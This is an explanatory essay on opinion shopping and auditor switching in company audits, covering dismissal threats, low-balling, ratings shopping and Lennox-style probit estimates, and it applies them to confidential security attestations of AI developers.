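# Opinion shopping and auditor switching, and what they mean for confidential security attestations of AI developers

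## What is opinion shopping, and what is a confidential attestation?

Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing, keeping, replacing or threatening to replace an auditor to get a more favourable opinion. The term comes from the auditing of company accounts. It is now relevant to AI because developers hire outside bodies to examine their security and safety, and a developer that picks and pays its own examiner has much the same relationship with it as a company has with its auditor. In early December 2026 the White House said that AI companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

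### Who hires the auditor and who relies on the opinion

Public companies in the United States publish financial statements, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, may require an accounting firm to audit them. The auditor examines whether the statements follow generally accepted accounting principles, the profession's standards for recording transactions, and then gives an opinion. Shareholders, lenders and prospective investors need that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Management has little need of it, since it wrote the statements and usually knows how the business is doing.

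Yet the company selects the auditor and pays the fee. In the law review article *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, Rietberg (1988) called this arrangement ironic and pointed out that a company could replace its auditor at any time, for virtually any reason or none. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that an auditor owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, stockholders and the investing public, but an auditor who displeases the client may lose the next year's fee. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US reform that followed several accounting scandals, the formal choice has belonged to the audit committee, a group of directors independent of management, but the company still pays the auditor.

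### What an auditor can conclude

A clean opinion, which accountants call "unqualified", means the auditor judges that the financial statements fairly present the company's finances. Any other opinion is called a modified opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the statements except for a stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements do not fairly present the company's finances. An auditor who lacks the information to reach any conclusion issues a disclaimer.

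Most research concerns the going-concern opinion, a modified opinion in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business over the coming year. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes how US auditors arrive at one. If the audit work raises substantial doubt about the company's survival, the auditor considers management's plans to address it and must report the doubt if it remains. The share price may then fall, rating agencies may downgrade the company's debt, and new capital becomes harder to raise. Managers, who often own shares or options, therefore have reason to avoid such a report.

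Rietberg noted that published modified opinions were very rare in the 1980s and thought it reasonable to assume that client and auditor usually kept negotiating over the accounts until the auditor could fairly sign a clean opinion. If so, much of the pressure on an auditor comes before there is any document for outsiders to read.

Large US companies also receive an internal control opinion, in which the auditor judges whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. These controls include rules about who may approve a payment and who checks the ledger afterwards. The worst finding is a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. The internal control opinion is the company audit opinion most similar to a security attestation, because it assesses the quality of protections rather than the accuracy of figures.

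An auditor switch is any change of auditor, whether the client dismisses the auditor or the auditor resigns. The SEC memorandum *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* (Coulson, 1988) also mentions auditors who decline to stand for re-election, which amounts to resigning at the end of a term. The distinction between dismissal and resignation matters because a client may dismiss an auditor to find a more agreeable one, whereas an auditor may resign because the client is pressing too hard.

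### The regulator's definition and the researchers'

In 1985 the SEC asked for public comment on opinion shopping, which it described as changing accountants to find one who would interpret accounting principles in a way that hid the economic substance of a transaction. In 1988 it defined the practice more broadly, as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that helps a company meet its reporting objectives, even though the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting". This definition includes searches that don't lead to a change of auditor, and it doesn't require that the existing auditor was about to issue a modified opinion.

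Most studies use a narrower sense, in which a company switches auditors to avoid a modified opinion. This sense is practical because researchers can count switches and opinions, but it leaves out a lot. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a research summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), draws attention to accounting estimates, such as how long a machine will last. Suppose a company wants to assume ten years of use, but its auditor thinks six is realistic. The longer life spreads the machine's cost over more years, which raises this year's reported profit. If the company finds an auditor who accepts ten years, it gets a clean opinion on flattering accounts. The first auditor might also have given a clean opinion, on less flattering accounts, in which case a study that compared only the opinions would not detect the shopping.

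Choi and colleagues distinguish two motives for switching auditors. A company that switches "for a different view" honestly believes that its auditor is too strict, and looks for another who sees the facts differently. One that switches "for impaired independence" wants an auditor who will give way under pressure. Both companies may end up with a better opinion, but only the second kind of switch implies a worse audit and fits the SEC's definition.

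Auditors have defended the search for other views by arguing that accounting requires judgment, and some have compared it to a patient seeking a second opinion. Rietberg rejected the comparison because a patient wants to learn the truth about a condition, while an opinion shopper already knows the answer it wants and is looking for someone to lend it credibility. Rietberg also argued that other people act on an audit opinion, whereas a medical opinion chiefly affects the patient. This argument is persuasive against companies that deliberately shop for an opinion but weaker against those with a real technical disagreement, and an outsider will often struggle to tell the two apart.

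Most companies probably switch auditors for reasons other than opinion shopping. About 70 per cent of companies that changed auditors in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service, according to trade figures that Rietberg cites, and mergers accounted for a fifth of that year's changes. Of the companies that switched between 1981 and 1984, 19 per cent had recently received some form of qualified opinion. None gave the opinion as its reason for leaving, but this proves little because a company that was opinion shopping would be unlikely to say so.

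### The forms it takes

In the most visible form of opinion shopping, a company receives a modified opinion one year and hires a different audit firm for the next. A company can also switch before the opinion is issued, because auditors raise objections while they work and management often knows what they will conclude. Rietberg gives a hypothetical example in which a manufacturer wants to keep heavy research spending out of its accounts. It sets up a subsidiary, sells the shares to outsiders, lends the subsidiary money and keeps a dominant position on its board. The auditor insists that the subsidiary's results belong in the parent's accounts and warns of a qualified opinion. The manufacturer then consults a second firm, which is willing to accept separate accounts, and replaces the first firm with it, so no modified opinion is ever issued.

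In that example the manufacturer asked the replacement for its opinion before appointing it, which is itself a form of opinion shopping. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* cites the Treadway Commission, a US panel on fraudulent financial reporting, which said that management may consult another auditor when it disagrees with its own. In a real case from 1985, the SEC alleged that Broadview Financial Corporation had overstated its revenue and net income by about $4 million. Besides its original auditor, Broadview had approached four of the eight largest accounting firms before it found an auditor that agreed with its accounting treatment. The company restated its accounts without admitting or denying guilt.

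A company can also shop for opinions by keeping its current auditor, if that auditor is more lenient than any likely successor would be. This doesn't appear in a list of auditor changes, so a researcher can detect it only by estimating what another auditor would have concluded.

Threats are harder still to observe. A client can imply that it will replace its auditor if the auditor issues a modified opinion. An auditor who fears losing future fees may yield, and then no switch follows. Rietberg thought this problem was more pervasive than actual switching, and added that auditors may feel pressure even without a threat, because they know that other firms would sign. He did not say how many such cases there were, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted them.

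Finally, a client can narrow the scope of the work so that the assessor never reaches the troublesome part. Auditing standards limit this in an audit of annual accounts, but a client has much more freedom to do it where the scope is settled by contract with the assessor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, warns that a narrow scope can let an organisation keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

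### Overstock.com in 2009

Choi and colleagues cite the online retailer Overstock.com, which had three audit firms within a year, as a case that raised suspicions of opinion shopping. In March 2009, its audit committee replaced PricewaterhouseCoopers with Grant Thornton. The company attributed the selection to a competitive bid, in a filing quoted in a critic's blog post, *Open Letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission*.

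Overstock had overpaid a fulfillment partner by $785,000 and later recovered the money. It recorded the refund as a reduction in its costs for the first quarter of 2009. Grant Thornton concluded that this was an error and advised the company to warn investors not to rely on its accounts for the first two quarters. In November the audit committee dismissed the firm. Overstock said Grant Thornton had revised its position on how the company should have recorded the $785,000 in 2008, according to RTTNews' *Overstock.com Engages KPMG As Auditor*.

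In a letter to the SEC, Grant Thornton (2009) called that account inaccurate. The firm wrote that it had learned of the overpayment from Overstock only in October and had never issued an audit opinion on any of the company's accounts. It had reviewed quarterly figures, which involves much less work than an audit. It added that other possible problems were still unresolved when Overstock dismissed it. Patrick Byrne, Overstock's chief executive, replied that Grant Thornton's account was the inaccurate one. According to RTTNews' *Overstock CEO Comments On Grant Thornton's Letter To SEC*, he told shareholders that the firm had been "comfortable" with the company's past accounting before it took the engagement, and had reviewed both sets of quarterly accounts before Overstock filed them.

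KPMG became the year's third firm. If Overstock was looking for leniency, it got little. The company later restated its accounts (*Winners and Losers in the Overstock Restatement*, on the accounting news site Going Concern), and KPMG found the company's internal controls insufficient (*Overstock.com Turns a Profit*, on the same site). These events are consistent with both a failed attempt at opinion shopping and Byrne's version, in which the company lost patience with an auditor that had changed its mind. Investors could at least compare the two versions, because US filing rules had made both public.

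### A confidential attestation of an AI developer's security

The most valuable thing an AI developer has to protect is usually its model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model. A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sets out five security levels for protecting weights. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

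A developer can hire an assessor, an outside body that examines its security or safety, to show others how good its protections are. In a confidential attestation, the assessor's full report stays secret and the public sees only a short letter with the conclusion. The assessor may read internal documents, interview staff and try to break in. The full report describes what the assessor tested, what it found and what the developer should fix. The letter might name the assessor, the systems and dates covered and the standard applied, and state that the protections met that standard.

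Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar scheme, in which the developer's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. The company may publish a summary with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. The summary would give the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, meaning how much confidence the work can support.

Similar security attestations already exist in other parts of the technology business. A common form is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls under US professional standards. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the controls of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR was responsible for describing its system, selecting the applicable criteria and stating the controls. The accountant gave an opinion on the description and on whether the stated controls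 were suitably designed. This division of work is normal for such reports, but it means that a favourable opinion can be no broader than the description the client supplied.

The secrecy has a legitimate purpose. A thief could use a full report on weight security to learn which weaknesses the assessor had found, and perhaps which detection systems had failed. The report may also contain trade secrets, or information that privacy law or export controls forbid the developer to share. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that public transparency cannot by itself give outsiders well-founded trust in these companies, and that experts with access to secret material have to examine it on the public's behalf.

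The drawback is that a letter from the only assessor a developer approached may be word-for-word identical to a letter from the fourth, hired after three others had refused to sign. The letter does not list abandoned engagements. Outsiders cannot easily learn about them elsewhere, because Brundage and colleagues found that developers and evaluators generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they have used.

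Readers of the letter also cannot see earlier drafts. Assessors have good reasons to show a developer a draft, since the developer can correct factual errors and supply evidence they missed, but the developer can also press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues want the assessor to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Someone who sees only the letter, however, cannot tell whether the conclusion was the same in the first draft.

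The letter also leaves out the previous assessor's view. Grant Thornton could tell the SEC, on the public record, that it disagreed with its former client and that questions were still open on the day it was dismissed. An AI developer's former assessor may have similar disagreements and open questions but be barred by a confidentiality agreement from disclosing them.

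## How can the power to hire and dismiss an assessor change the opinion?

A client that controls the appointment can pressure its current assessor, or it can look for one who would give a favourable opinion without pressure. The accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo's definition of audit quality helps to separate these two mechanisms. In 1981 she defined it as the probability, in the market's judgment, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it (cited in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*).

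Suppose an assessor discovers a serious deficiency 80 per cent of the time and always reports what it discovers. It will wrongly pass a deficient company 20 per cent of the time. If pressure leads it to keep quiet about a quarter of the deficiencies it discovers, that figure doubles to 40 per cent. A company can also make a wrong pass more likely without any assessor keeping quiet, by choosing one that is less likely to discover a deficiency or to think it serious.

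### How a low first fee creates pressure

In DeAngelo's account of the pressure, the first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work, and later audits cost less. A new auditor would have to pay for the same learning, so the existing auditor can charge more than its costs and still keep the client. Audit firms foresee these later profits and compete for them by bidding below cost for the first year, a practice known as low-balling.

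Suppose, with invented figures, that the first audit costs the auditor $130,000 and each of the next four costs $100,000, including a normal return. The existing auditor can charge $110,000 in each later year, so those four years bring in $40,000 more than they cost. Firms competing for the client will therefore bid the first fee down to $90,000, the level at which the winner breaks even over the five years, ignoring interest. After the first year, the remaining $40,000 is a quasi-rent, the future profit that the auditor expects from keeping the client and would lose if dismissed.

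The client can pressure the auditor only by threatening to take away the $40,000 in profits still to come. The low first fee doesn't add to this pressure, because by the second year the auditor has already lost that money, whatever it decides to sign. An auditor who charged full price in the first year and expected the same later profits would face the same pressure.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest, because it may lose them if people discover that it has covered up for one client. The quasi-rents from those other clients therefore serve as collateral. In the simplest case, the auditor is certain to be dismissed if it refuses to sign a bad opinion, and certain to lose every client if it signs and is discovered. Signing is then profitable only if the chance of discovery is smaller than this client's share of the auditor's total quasi-rents. Any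 chance above 2 per cent is enough to deter a firm with fifty equal clients, while for a firm with three the chance must be above 33 per cent.

DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, similarly treats spreading fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. However, size helps little if one client supplies half the profits. Among companies whose audit partner changed, *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (2016) found that shopping was more likely to succeed when the company was economically important to the audit firm.

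Simunic and Stein had doubts about this theory because nobody had yet shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve, and because they found the supposed link between an auditor's collateral and its ability to discover problems very vague. The lack of evidence for a learning curve may not matter much, since any cost of changing auditors, including the client's own staff time, lets the existing auditor charge more than its costs. The second objection is harder to answer, because collateral gives an auditor a reason to report what it knows but doesn't obviously make it better at finding problems.

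An auditor may also yield without making the calculated decision that the theory assumes. *Contingent economic rents* reports an experiment with 73 partners from four of the five largest accounting firms at the time. The researchers varied whether the engagement involved low-balling and whether the client also brought in revenue from other services. Money at stake strengthened the partners' initial wish to keep the client, and they then interpreted the information more favourably before reaching a decision. A partner in that position might sincerely believe the resulting opinion, and the client would not have needed to make a threat.

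### When a threat of dismissal works

An auditor that earns a quasi-rent from a client loses it if the client leaves, but the client gains by leaving only if another auditor would reach a different conclusion. *Audit Pricing and Independence* (Magee and Tseng, 1990) therefore treats disagreement among auditors as a condition for the threat of dismissal to work. Where accounting rules leave only one defensible answer, even a client that is very profitable for its auditor has little leverage over it.

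Switching auditors can also hurt the client. Teoh (1992), in *Auditor Independence, Dismissal Threats, and the Market Reaction to Auditor Switches*, considered dismissal threats together with investors' reactions. If investors suspect that the departing auditor had found a problem, the share price may fall more than it would have after a modified opinion. The client would then be foolish to carry out its threat, and an auditor who understands this can ignore it.

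In the model in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (Dye, 1991), a company almost never replaces its auditor if both know the same things about the company's finances and the financial statements can convey them. Replacement becomes likely when the company knows more than the auditor, and more likely still as the company's information improves or the auditor's gets worse. A dismissed auditor may therefore simply have been wrong, a situation Choi and colleagues call switching for a different view.

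*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) offers some support for this benign reading. It studied US companies that moved between offices of one audit firm and found that successful shopping was more common among those at low risk of bankruptcy, for which a going-concern opinion would more often have been a false alarm.

Dye also explained low-balling without a learning curve, by its effect on what auditors are willing to attest, so low first fees remain a concern even if the doubts about learning curves are right. But Dye's model is about replacements that outsiders can see and interpret. If a company can replace its assessor in secret, outsiders will not draw any conclusion from the change, and a company with bad news can switch as easily as one with good news.

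The effect also depends on who in the company can dismiss the auditor. *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (Lee and Gu, 1998) models a company with an owner, a manager and an auditor, in which the manager can pay the auditor to mislead the owner. It shows that low-balling combined with legal liability can be efficient. One interpretation is that an auditor who expects future profits has reason to please whoever can take them away. Those profits give the auditor a motive to go along with the manager's accounts if the manager has the power to dismiss, but they encourage honesty if that power belongs to an owner who would dismiss a dishonest auditor.

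### How honest assessors can produce a lenient result

A company can improve its chance of a favourable opinion by choosing its assessor, even if no assessor ever yields to a client. Suppose there are three honest assessors. Two of them wrongly pass a deficient company 5 per cent of the time, and the third, which tests less or applies a looser standard, does so 50 per cent of the time. A deficient company assigned one of the three at random would have a 20 per cent chance of passing, but one that knows their habits can hire the third and have a 50 per cent chance. It makes one appointment, pays an ordinary fee and dismisses nobody. The lenient assessor would have treated any other client the same way, so an investigation of its independence would find nothing wrong.

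A company that does not know which assessors are lenient can find out by trying several. Trying several also helps if all assessors are equally strict. Suppose each wrongly passes a deficient company with probability 0.2, and their errors are independent. The chance that three in a row refuse is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of at least one clean letter is 0.488. To get the same chance by pressuring a single assessor, the company would have to get that assessor to suppress 36 per cent of the deficiencies it discovered.

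How much opinion shopping misleads readers depends on how many companies are deficient. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 companies are deficient, and an assessor passes a sound company with probability 0.95 and a deficient one with probability 0.2. If each company approaches one assessor, 60 deficient and 665 sound companies get clean letters, so about 8 per cent of the letters are wrong. If each can quietly try up to three, about 146 deficient companies and nearly all 700 sound ones get clean letters, and the share that are wrong rises to about 17 per cent.

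| Assessors a company may try | Chance that a deficient company gets a clean letter | Deficient companies among holders of clean letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% |
| 3 | 49% | 17% |
| 5 | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 89% | 28% |

With unlimited attempts, the last column would approach 30 per cent, the share of deficient companies in the whole population, so a clean letter would be worthless as evidence.

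Independence is a strong assumption. Assessors who follow the same checklist, or rely on the same documents from the client, will tend to miss the same things. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all three would give the same verdict, so trying a second and third assessor would leave the chance of a wrong pass at 20 per cent. If all three shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be the average of 20 and 48.8 per cent, or about 34 per cent, and about 13 per cent of clean letters would be wrong. Correlation limits what a company can gain from shopping, but it is a poor safeguard to aim for because assessors who share a blind spot also give honest clients no useful second view.

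Companies can end up with a more lenient auditor without looking for one. In *An Information-Based Theory of Auditor Switching*, Deng, Li and Zhou modelled a tender in which the existing auditor knows how complex or risky the client is to audit and a rival does not. The rival tends to win the clients it has underpriced, a problem known as the winner's curse. Difficult clients are therefore more likely to switch, and they are also the ones whose favourable reports an auditor is most likely to approve by mistake. Clients that switch pay less on average and get more favourable reports, even though nobody in the model colludes. Better opinions after a switch therefore don't prove that the company was shopping for them.

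### Why unpublished ratings matter

Credit ratings involve the same kind of selection, but the agencies give grades instead of a pass or a refusal. A bank that issues a security can pay several agencies to rate it and publish only the ratings it likes. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp modelled this practice, known as ratings shopping. They assumed that each agency's forecast of an asset's value might be too high or too low in a given case but was right on average. If issuers can withhold the lower forecasts, the published ones are too high on average, even though every agency has done honest work.

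The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If the errors of two agencies are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade, the higher of their two ratings will be about 0.56 of a grade too high on average. With three agencies, the highest rating will be about 0.85 of a grade too high. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a grade, both biases are a tenth as large. Publishing every rating would remove this bias, because readers could take the average.

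Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning to explain the inflated ratings of the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s and could already shop for them, but Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping became more attractive as assets grew more complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by hiding one opinion, but their honest forecasts for a complex asset vary more, so the issuer gains more by withholding the worst. An AI developer's security is probably closer to the complex end, since it depends on staff, software, buildings and the abilities of attackers the assessor has never met.

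### When readers can allow for hidden attempts

Readers who know how much shopping goes on can correct for it. If everyone knows that companies try up to three assessors, an investor who sees a clean letter can put the chance of a deficiency at 17 per cent instead of 8. Readers are then not misled on average, but the letter is still less informative. A clean letter multiplies the odds that a company is sound by 4.75 with one attempt, but by only about 2 with three. This also hurts sound companies, because readers trust them less than their security deserves.

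The correction is cruder when some companies shop and others don't. If half of them try up to three assessors, half try only one and all the letters look alike, readers have to apply the overall figure of about 13 per cent to every letter. That is too harsh on companies that made a single attempt and too generous to the rest. Companies that made a single attempt would gain by proving it, and if proof were easy to provide, readers could reasonably grow suspicious of companies that offered none. That inference fails if a confidentiality agreement forbids the disclosure or if nobody can check it.

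In principle, readers could also estimate how much shopping occurs from the number of letters. In the example, 725 companies in 1,000 obtain a letter if each has a single attempt, and about 846 do if each has up to three. But a high pass rate may instead mean that most companies are sound, and readers can't tell the two explanations apart without knowing the true share of deficient companies. Even if they knew that share, they could infer very little from the count because there are only a handful of AI developers.

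A company that knows from the start which assessor is lenient needs only one attempt, so even a complete list of attempts would not expose it. Its record would look the same as that of a company that chose its assessor for competence. To tell the two apart, readers would need to know how often each assessor refuses to sign and how often its clean letters later prove wrong.

### Lu's case that independence survives

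Lu (2006), in *Does Opinion Shopping Impair Auditor Independence and Audit Quality?*, analysed dismissal threats and opinion shopping together and concluded that neither compromises the independence of the outgoing or incoming auditor. In Lu's model, the incoming auditor does a better audit than the outgoing one, but switching makes overstated accounts more likely and understated accounts less likely.

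Selection can explain how these results are consistent. A company has reason to leave an auditor whose honest mistake would make its accounts look worse, and to keep one whose honest mistake makes them look better. The mistakes that remain in published opinions are then the flattering ones, however careful each auditor is, so independence is not enough to make those opinions reliable as a group.

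Lu also found that companies gain less from shopping because the capital market and the incoming auditor react to the switch. Both can react only if they know about it. The incoming auditor also needs a reason to be more careful with a client that has just left another auditor, and the obvious one is legal liability, since investors may sue an auditor who approves misleading accounts. Lu's conclusion is therefore hard to apply where the new assessor may not know that it had a predecessor, readers never hear of the change and nobody outside can sue. It is in doubt even for company audits, because Choi and colleagues found lower audit quality after switches that they attributed to shopping.

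### Reputation, liability and the cost of switching

Reputation should restrain an assessor that would otherwise yield to its client. Simunic and Stein describe an argument that readers, who cannot see the details of an examination, have to base their trust on something visible, such as the auditor's name. The argument is stronger for a confidential attestation, where the name may be most of what the public has to go on. But an assessor's reputation suffers only if its mistakes come to light. A company that goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion publicly embarrasses its auditor, whereas poor security may go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks or the thief is careful.

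The early evidence that investors care about an auditor's name was also weak. Simunic and Stein cite a test on 51 listed companies that switched between one of the eight largest audit firms and a smaller one between 1973 and 1979. Share prices tended to rise after moves to a large firm and fall after moves to a small one, as the theory predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers who ran the test thought the effect might be too small for their methods to detect. Another difficulty is that an assessor has a reputation among clients as well as readers, and being known as easy to satisfy may bring in business.

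The threat of damages can make yielding to a client more expensive than losing the client. In a traditional partnership, the partners may have to pay the firm's debts out of their own property, while a corporation's shareholders normally risk only what they invested. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* found that shopping was less likely to succeed at audit firms formed as partnerships. This is consistent with personal liability making auditors less willing to yield, although the two kinds of firm may differ in other ways. Liability is probably less effective against selection, because an assessor who honestly applies a loose but accepted standard may have done nothing that a court would call negligent.

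Switching costs also protect auditors from dismissal. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2013), in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Among clients of the four largest audit firms, larger and more complex companies were less likely to dismiss their auditors afterwards, which suggests that high switching costs and a shortage of alternatives discourage companies from switching. A company may keep a bad auditor for the same reason. Switching costs make a threat of dismissal less believable, but because they are one source of the quasi-rent, they also increase the auditor's loss if the client carries out the threat. They do not restrain a company that has not yet appointed anyone, such as a developer commissioning its first attestation.

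## Do companies get better audit opinions by changing auditors?

Researchers who compared companies' opinions before and after a change of auditor found no general improvement, and US studies in the 1990s concluded that opinion shopping was futile. Since 2000 most studies have instead asked what the old auditor would have concluded if it had stayed, and they usually find that changing auditors helps. The newer question is the right one, but nobody can observe the answer, so the results depend heavily on a statistical model.

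### The early studies

*Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching* (Chow and Rice, 1982) examined a random sample of companies registered with the SEC. Companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, which is consistent with opinion shopping. However, they did not systematically move to audit firms that had issued proportionally fewer qualified opinions. Limited evidence also suggested that companies that switched after a qualified opinion did not get more clean opinions afterwards.

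Gul's *A note on audit qualifications and switches* found much the same in Hong Kong between 1981 and 1988. Companies with qualified reports changed auditors more often, but switching was unlikely to produce a clean report. Small audit firms issued more qualified reports than large ones, which counts against the idea that a company can find leniency by moving to a smaller firm, although small firms may have had weaker clients.

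Krishnan (1994) and Krishnan and Stephens (1995) also found no improvement in audit opinions after switches in the United States, according to Choi and colleagues' review of this work. Smith (1986) looked at 139 switches that followed modified opinions and suspected opinion shopping in only five. Krishnan found that auditors had been stricter with the companies that later left than with those that stayed, and suggested that companies left because of this strictness rather than the qualified opinion itself. If so, an auditor's latest published opinion is a poor guide to why its client left.

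### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Choi and colleagues studied US companies outside finance and utilities from 2004 to 2012, counting each company once for every year it was in the data. Their counts show how the early result can arise.

| Last year's opinion | Auditor this year | Company-years | Share with a going-concern opinion this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern | Same | 2,640 | 84% |
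| Going-concern | New | 554 | 82% |
| Clean | Same | 25,169 | 5% |
| Clean | New | 1,970 | 11% |

Companies with a going-concern opinion were almost as likely to get another if they switched auditors as if they stayed. Companies with a clean opinion got another 95 per cent of the time if they stayed and 89 per cent of the time if they switched. Across all 2,524 switches, going-concern opinions rose from 554 to 672. On these figures alone, a company that wanted a clean opinion would have done better to keep its auditor.

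But the companies that switched tended to be smaller and less profitable than the rest, and such companies get more going-concern opinions whoever audits them. Suppose these companies would have received 750 going-concern opinions if they had kept their old auditors. Switching would then have prevented 78 of them, even though the total went up.

A comparison with last year's opinion also misses companies that switch auditors before the old one can publish a warning. If such a company goes from one clean opinion to another, a researcher will record no improvement, even though the company avoided the warning by switching.

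A study of switches alone also leaves out every company that shopped by keeping a lenient auditor.

### Estimating the opinion a company avoided

*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) introduced a way to deal with these problems. The method compares the opinion a company could expect after switching or keeping its auditor with the opinion it could have expected after the opposite choice. Lennox found that UK companies from 1988 to 1994 would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had each made the opposite choice.

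The method uses two equations, both of a kind called a probit model. A probit model adds up a company's characteristics to make a score, then uses a bell curve to turn the score into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent, a score of 1 to 84 per cent and a score of −1 to 16 per cent. The first equation predicts the opinion:

*score for a modified opinion = a + b × M + c × D + d × (M × D) + company characteristics*

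M is 1 if last year's opinion was modified and 0 if it was clean. D is 1 if the company has dismissed its auditor and 0 if it has kept it. The characteristics include profitability, debt, size and growth. After estimating the equation from all the companies, the researcher calculates each company's probability of a modified opinion twice, once for the choice it made and once for the choice it didn't make. P(keep) is the probability with D set to 0, and P(dismiss) is the probability with D set to 1.

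The second equation predicts whether the company will dismiss its auditor:

*score for a dismissal = e + f × (P(keep) − P(dismiss)) + company characteristics*

If f is positive, companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor when a new one would be less likely to issue a modified opinion. Lennox treats this as evidence of successful opinion shopping.

*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) repeated the analysis with US companies from 1996 to 1998. The estimates were 2.07 for b, 0.17 for c, −0.85 for d and about 1.77 for f. Two invented companies illustrate what these estimates imply. The first had a modified opinion last year and scores 0.50 in the first equation if it keeps its auditor. The second had a clean opinion and scores −1.50. In this example, each would have a 4.3 per cent chance of dismissing its auditor, the average in Lennox's data, if the choice made no difference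 to its opinion.

| | Modified opinion last year | Clean opinion last year |
|---|---|---|
| Score if it keeps its auditor | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Chance of a modified opinion | 69% | 7% |
| Score if it dismisses its auditor | 0.50 + 0.17 − 0.85 = −0.18 | −1.50 + 0.17 = −1.33 |
| Chance of a modified opinion | 43% | 9% |
| Chance that it dismisses its auditor | about 10% | about 4% |

The first company can cut its risk of a modified opinion by 26 percentage points by changing auditors, and its chance of dismissing its auditor more than doubles. The second would slightly increase its risk by changing, so it becomes a little more likely to stay. Even the first company keeps its auditor nine times out of ten, because many other things also influence the decision.

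The US data contained 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 dismissals, with resignations left out. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent. For those 142, the predicted chance of a modified opinion was on average 18 percentage points lower with the new auditor than with the old one. For the other 686, it was about 1.7 points higher. Averaged over all 828 dismissals, the reduction is less than 2 points, which helps to explain why earlier researchers had missed it.

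The earlier UK and US findings may have disagreed because US companies had to disclose much more about a change of auditor, which might have discouraged shopping, or because the US researchers used the wrong test. Lennox found shopping in the United States with the same method, so the choice of test is the better explanation.

### What the 17 per cent measures

Lennox counts a dismissal as shopping if P(keep) is higher than P(dismiss). With the estimates above, a new auditor adds 0.17 to a company's score if its last opinion was clean and subtracts 0.68 if it was modified. The company's finances affect the size of the gap between the two probabilities but not which is higher. The 142 dismissals behind the 17 per cent estimate must therefore be exactly those in which the old auditor's last opinion was modified.

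So the figure includes companies that had a modified opinion and switched auditors only to save money. It excludes companies with a clean record that switched because their auditor had privately threatened a modified opinion, although this is one of the clearest forms of opinion shopping. These errors work in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger.

Lennox's second equation, for dismissals, has a related problem. Companies may dismiss an auditor because they resent last year's opinion, without expecting a better one. The equation does not include that opinion as a separate influence, so f may reflect some of this resentment. Chow and Rice had already shown that companies leave more often after qualified opinions. Lennox added the finding that these companies then got better opinions from new auditors than similar companies that stayed, once the equation had allowed for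 their finances.

The timing of the dismissals fits the shopping explanation fairly well. The 142 came on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, and the others 105 days before. Lennox suggested that a company may wait until it is reasonably sure what its auditor will conclude, may want to leave the new auditor little time to find problems, or may need longer to find one that will comply. There may also be a more innocent reason, since companies with a recent modified opinion are often in financial trouble and respectable audit firms may take longer to accept them.

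Even if all 142 companies were shopping, the direct effect on published opinions was small. An average reduction of 18 percentage points across 142 companies comes to about 26 modified opinions avoided over three years, during which auditors in the sample issued 1,321. This estimate leaves out opinions that companies avoided by keeping a lenient auditor or by threatening a strict one.

### After the reforms of 2002

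Choi and colleagues tested whether opinion shopping continued after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They used 30,333 company-years from 2004 to 2012 and a version of Lennox's method that let more of a company's characteristics affect how a new auditor would differ from the old one. Companies were again more likely to switch when the model predicted that switching would get them a better opinion. The researchers classed 1,004 of the 2,524 switches (40 per cent) as shopping.

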